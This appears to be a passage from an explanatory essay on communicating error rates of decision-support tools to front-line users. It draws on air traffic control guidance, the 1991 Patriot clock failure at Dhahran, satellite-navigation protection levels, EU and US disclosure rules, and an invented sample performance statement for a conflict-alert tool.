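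In their 2017 review, Zingale, Masalonis and colleagues stressed that users need examples of the conditions in which a tool is more and less reliable. Yet they judged each course on its purpose, assessments, navigation, content and pace, with no separate heading for reliability, and the four recommendations in their summary do not mention it. They did not review classroom teaching, so some instructors may have covered reliability there. The finding also does not show whether anybody had measured error rates that the course designers could have used.

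*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, 2003) contains non-mandatory advice from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Kelly considers it essential for controllers to learn why, and under what conditions, a tool might make errors. Kelly wants them to hear about known limitations in advance, so that the errors do not surprise them, and to practise with common errors in a simulator. The guidelines also recommend that controllers train other controllers, who may trust a colleague more than a software engineer. Because the engineer will know the system better, as Kelly concedes, controllers who act as trainers need the error figures in writing.

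Whoever writes down the figure also has to state what it is a percentage of. According to Kelly, experience with short-term conflict alerts suggests that a false-alarm rate of "a few per cent" is acceptable if the system never misses a real close conflict. The invented tool from earlier sections would come close to that rate if the phrase means a few per cent of harmless pairs, but not if it means a few per cent of alerts, since 85 per cent of the tool's alerts were false. A course designer who copied Kelly's phrase into a slide without explaining which was meant could mislead the class.

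The last stage of communication is the controller's screen. Zingale and Woroch suggest showing a more reliable recommendation in green and a less reliable one in yellow, or filling a bar to different levels. A controller can read a colour at a glance, but she needs training to know what it means, because a tool that turns green at 70 per cent reliability looks the same as one that turns green at 95 per cent.

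Controllers may be required to judge whether their equipment is capable enough for an automated procedure. The FAA's 2017 instructions, which the handbook quotes, direct air traffic staff to prefer automated procedures when workload, communications and "equipment capabilities permit". Without the error figures, staff can only guess at the equipment's capabilities.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

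On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traces the failure to an error in the battery's clock. The error grew steadily for as long as the system ran. The Army had data showing how fast it grew, but its warning to users gave no figure.

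To follow a missile, the Patriot's computer predicts where it will be when the radar next scans, and examines only a small region around that point, called the *range gate*. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer had to convert to seconds for the prediction. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so it cut the value short by about a ten-millionth of a second. The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, so the computer's time fell behind by about 0.0034 seconds an hour.

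GAO's figures imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At that speed, the range gate moves off target by nearly seven metres for every hour the system runs.

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres | 250% |

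Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The 20 per cent figure comes from Israeli recordings, the 50 per cent figure from GAO's linear extrapolation, and the 250 per cent figure from extending that extrapolation further.

The clock error hardly mattered under the conditions the Army had planned for. The Patriot's designers expected the system to move often, run for only a few hours in one place, and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. After four hours, the error would have shifted the gate for such an aircraft by about nine metres. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept batteries in fixed positions and ran them for days, against missiles that flew two and a half times as fast.

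The Israeli military found the problem because it had attached data recorders to its Patriots. US commanders also had recorders but did not use them because they feared that they might cause a shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data, which showed the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and included a correction in new software, which they released on 16 February. But they assumed that the Israelis' long running times were unusual and did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. A shift of 20 per cent in eight hours is 2.5 percentage points an hour, so the shift reaches 50 per cent after 20 hours.

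On 21 February the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The message gave no number of hours. Officials later told GAO that they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they had seen no need for more detail. When the Scud arrived four days later, the battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the following day.

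A crew that knew the system's time limit could easily have acted on it. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Doing this every eight hours would have kept the shift to 20 per cent or less and taken less than five minutes a day. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, so they could presumably have taken turns restarting. The message might have read: "Restart every eight hours. After 20 hours the system cannot track a Scud."

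GAO does not report whether the crew at Dhahran saw the message, and a battery that tracked the Scud might still have failed to destroy it. The clock error was also a software fault, not an ordinary error within a design bound, but the crews still needed to know how large it could become, when it would matter, and what to do then. The Army did not learn to pass on such information. Test results about misclassified aircraft also did not reach Patriot operators before the shootdowns of 2003.

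### Satellite navigation computes its own bound

A pilot who uses satellite navigation to land in cloud also relies on a system whose error changes with conditions. The receiver recalculates an upper bound on its error throughout the approach and warns the crew if the bound becomes too large, so the crew does not have to depend on a manual for this information.

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. Each measurement is slightly wrong because of errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits, delays in the atmosphere, and noise in the receiver. In the US and Europe, ground stations at precisely known positions track the same satellites. Operators use the stations' measurements to broadcast corrections, with an estimate of how much error may remain after each one.

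The receiver cannot know its true error, since it would simply subtract an error it knew. It can, however, calculate how large the error might be. Call the standard deviation of the remaining error for satellite i σᵢ. The positions of the satellites in the sky determine how strongly an error in each distance affects the calculated height. Call this factor sᵢ, so that an error of one metre for satellite i moves the height by sᵢ metres. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the height is

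σ_V = √(s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + … )

The receiver multiplies this to get the *vertical protection level*:

vertical protection level = 5.33 × σ_V

On a bell curve, an error of more than 5.33 standard deviations in either direction has a probability of about one in ten million. The receiver calculates a horizontal protection level in a similar way.

Finally, the receiver compares each protection level with an *alert limit*, the largest error that the procedure can tolerate. For approaches in which the crew may descend to 200 feet before seeing the runway, the vertical alert limit is 35 metres. If σ_V is three metres, the protection level is 16 metres and the approach can continue. Suppose the receiver then loses two satellites and σ_V rises to seven metres, which raises the protection level to 37 metres. The receiver withdraws the approach and alerts the crew, who have to use a less demanding procedure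 or break off the landing.

Crews sometimes lose a safe approach to a kind of false alarm, in which the protection level exceeds the alert limit even though the true error might be only two metres. The dangerous case is the opposite, when the true error exceeds the alert limit but the protection level does not. Aviation standards allow a probability of no more than about two in ten million per approach that the position is dangerously wrong without a timely warning.

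The bound is only as reliable as the σᵢ values used to calculate it. Real errors do not follow a bell curve exactly, so engineers overstate the spread until the curve covers the large errors too. The ground network also has to detect a faulty satellite and warn receivers within about six seconds. Otherwise, the receiver would use bad data to calculate a protection level that looked safe.

Pilots do not usually need to see the protection level, because the receiver compares it with the limit set for the procedure and warns them if it exceeds that limit. Crews learn in advance how to respond to the warning. At Dhahran, nobody had calculated the limit, and the crews had no instructions for what to do when they reached it.

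A conflict tool could copy part of this. Suppose it predicts a gap of eight miles where the minimum is five. If the standard deviation is one mile, subtracting a margin of two standard deviations leaves six miles. If it is three miles, the same calculation leaves only two, and the tool could display "unable to confirm separation" instead of showing no warning. The tool could not easily copy the very small probability, because satellite navigation has ground stations at exactly known positions that can check the errors continuously, and no comparable station can check what a pilot intends to do. A two-standard-deviation margin would be an estimate of ordinary error, and the display should not suggest anything stronger.

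### What disclosure rules require

Most decision-support tools do not compute a bound like this, so users depend on what developers are required to disclose. The table compares the main rules and documents in Europe and the US.

| Rule or document | Figure required | Who receives it | Does it reach the front-line user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, on measures the provider chooses | The organisation using the system | Limitations should; a number may not |
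| EU aviation rules on AI | None settled yet | To be decided | Proposals include warnings to users |
| US medical devices | Depends on the type of device | The regulator and the buyer | Only through the labelling |
| US clinical software exempt from device rules | None, though the regulator recommends test results | Health professionals | If the developer follows the advice |
| AI model and system cards | Mostly the developer's choice | Anyone who looks for them | Rarely |

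The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general duty to state an error rate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, contains the relevant articles. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include two of the things a controller would want, the accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that may affect it.

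The instructions go to the "deployer", which the Act defines as the person or body that uses the system under its authority. In a hospital or control centre, this is normally the employer. Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. An employer could probably satisfy that requirement with a training session that contained no numbers.

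The Act also lets the provider choose the measure of accuracy. The maker of a tool like the FAA's Conflict Probe might declare that it was 92 per cent accurate, and the maker of a tool like the Epic sepsis model might declare its AUC. A user could not work out from either figure how many alerts were false. The text does not require providers to report misses and false alarms separately, though one could argue that declaring only accuracy or AUC breaches Article 13, which requires information to be complete, clear and relevant to deployers. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually narrow the choice.

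None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The stated reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt, so the Act would not have helped a Patriot crew.

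The Act does not directly impose Articles 13 to 15 on products that civil aviation law regulates separately. Instead, its high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out how the 2026 regulation adds this wording to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law, while leaving aviation's own authorities in charge. Taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it, so a European controller will not automatically gain a right to her tool's error rate in 2028. Her tool might not even count as AI, because the Act's definition covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs and may exclude a program that projects two flight paths with fixed formulas.

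In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, and it planned a second to apply them to particular fields. In its more concrete 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA wanted systems to monitor whether their inputs and outputs stay within the limits for which developers have shown adequate performance, and to tell users when they do not. It also wanted training to cover how users should respond. Satellite navigation uses a similar approach. Such warnings could be more useful to a busy controller than an accuracy figure in a manual, but they depend on the developer finding a way to detect unfamiliar conditions automatically, which is hard when the problem is an instruction that never reached the computer.

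In the US, the rules for medical software depend on whether it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires devices that mark suspicious areas on medical images to have labelling that summarises performance tests in detail and describes situations in which the software may perform poorly. Requirements for other types of device vary. The labelling comes with the product, but a doctor who reads scans on a hospital workstation may never open it.

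Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. In its guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe the evidence behind the advice and the results of validation. This information is at least meant for the person who makes the decision. But developers do not need the FDA's approval to sell exempt software, so nobody at the agency checks the figures in advance.

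Electronic health records come under a separate certification scheme. Since January 2025, developers have had to include information about the predictive tools they supply, such as how well each one performed in tests. They must give access to this information only to a limited set of users, which need not include the nurse who receives the alerts. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these requirements as part of wider deregulation, so hospitals would be unwise to depend on them.

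Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly choose which performance figures to publish. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document stating a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups and conditions. Large AI companies now publish much longer *system cards* with their main models, which include benchmark scores and safety test results. Researchers and corporate buyers can learn a good deal from these, but a traffic manager who asks such a model to calculate a delay is unlikely to find an error rate for that kind of question. Her screen will typically show only a notice that the model can make mistakes, with no indication of how often.

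Under nearly all these schemes, the developer only has to give the figures to the employer or buyer, or publish them. Somebody at the control centre therefore has to turn them into a document controllers can use, and replace it whenever the tool changes.

### A performance statement for one tool

The statement below is for a conflict tool at a centre, both invented. Engineers tested the tool on 40,000 pairs of aircraft, 400 of which would have come into conflict without intervention. Overall, it missed 10 per cent of conflicts, and 15 per cent of its alerts were real, the same rates as the invented tool in earlier sections. The statement leaves out those averages because the tool performs much worse when aircraft climb or descend. It gives most results as counts and includes the base rate so that other centres can adapt the figures to their own traffic.

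The controller would study the whole page in training and practise with examples of each kind of error. At her desk, she would need only the instructions at the end and the tool's miss rates, which are about one in 20 for conflicts between level aircraft and more than one in five when either aircraft is changing height. The centre's safety office would be responsible for the page and would withdraw it when the software or its settings changed.

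| Results (95% interval in brackets) | Both aircraft level | Either aircraft climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Base rate: real conflicts per 1,000 pairs | 9 | 12 |
| Conflicts missed, per 100 real conflicts | 5 (3 to 8) | 22 (15 to 30) |
| False alarms, per 100 harmless pairs | 3.6 (3.4 to 3.8) | 9.3 (8.7 to 9.9) |
| Real conflicts, per 100 alerts | 20 (18 to 22) | 9 (8 to 11) |
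| Real conflicts among pairs with no alert | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 350 |

| Conditions and instructions | |
|---|---|
| Tool | Conflict Alert, version 4.2, standard threshold |
| Issued | 1 September 2026 |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, or at any change of software or settings |
| What counts as a conflict | Two aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other in the next two minutes if nobody acted |
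| Test data | This centre's recorded traffic, March to May 2026 |
| What the intervals cover | Chance variation in the test cases only; they do not allow for new traffic patterns or errors in the recordings |
| Tested conditions | Radar reports no more than 12 seconds old; forecast wind within 30 knots of measured wind |
| Not tested | Formation flights; aircraft in holding patterns; instructions not entered in the system |
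| When you get an alert | Check the pair at once, every time. Most alerts are false, but a real one leaves two minutes or less. |
| When there is no alert | Keep scanning, and look first at aircraft that are climbing or descending. |
| Outside the tested conditions | The tool shows "LIMITED" if radar or wind data are out of range. It cannot detect the untested cases above. In all of them, still check any alert, but do not treat silence as a sign of safety. Check separation yourself and tell the supervisor. |
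| If you suspect a missed conflict | Report it to the safety office before the end of the shift, so that staff can save the recording. |
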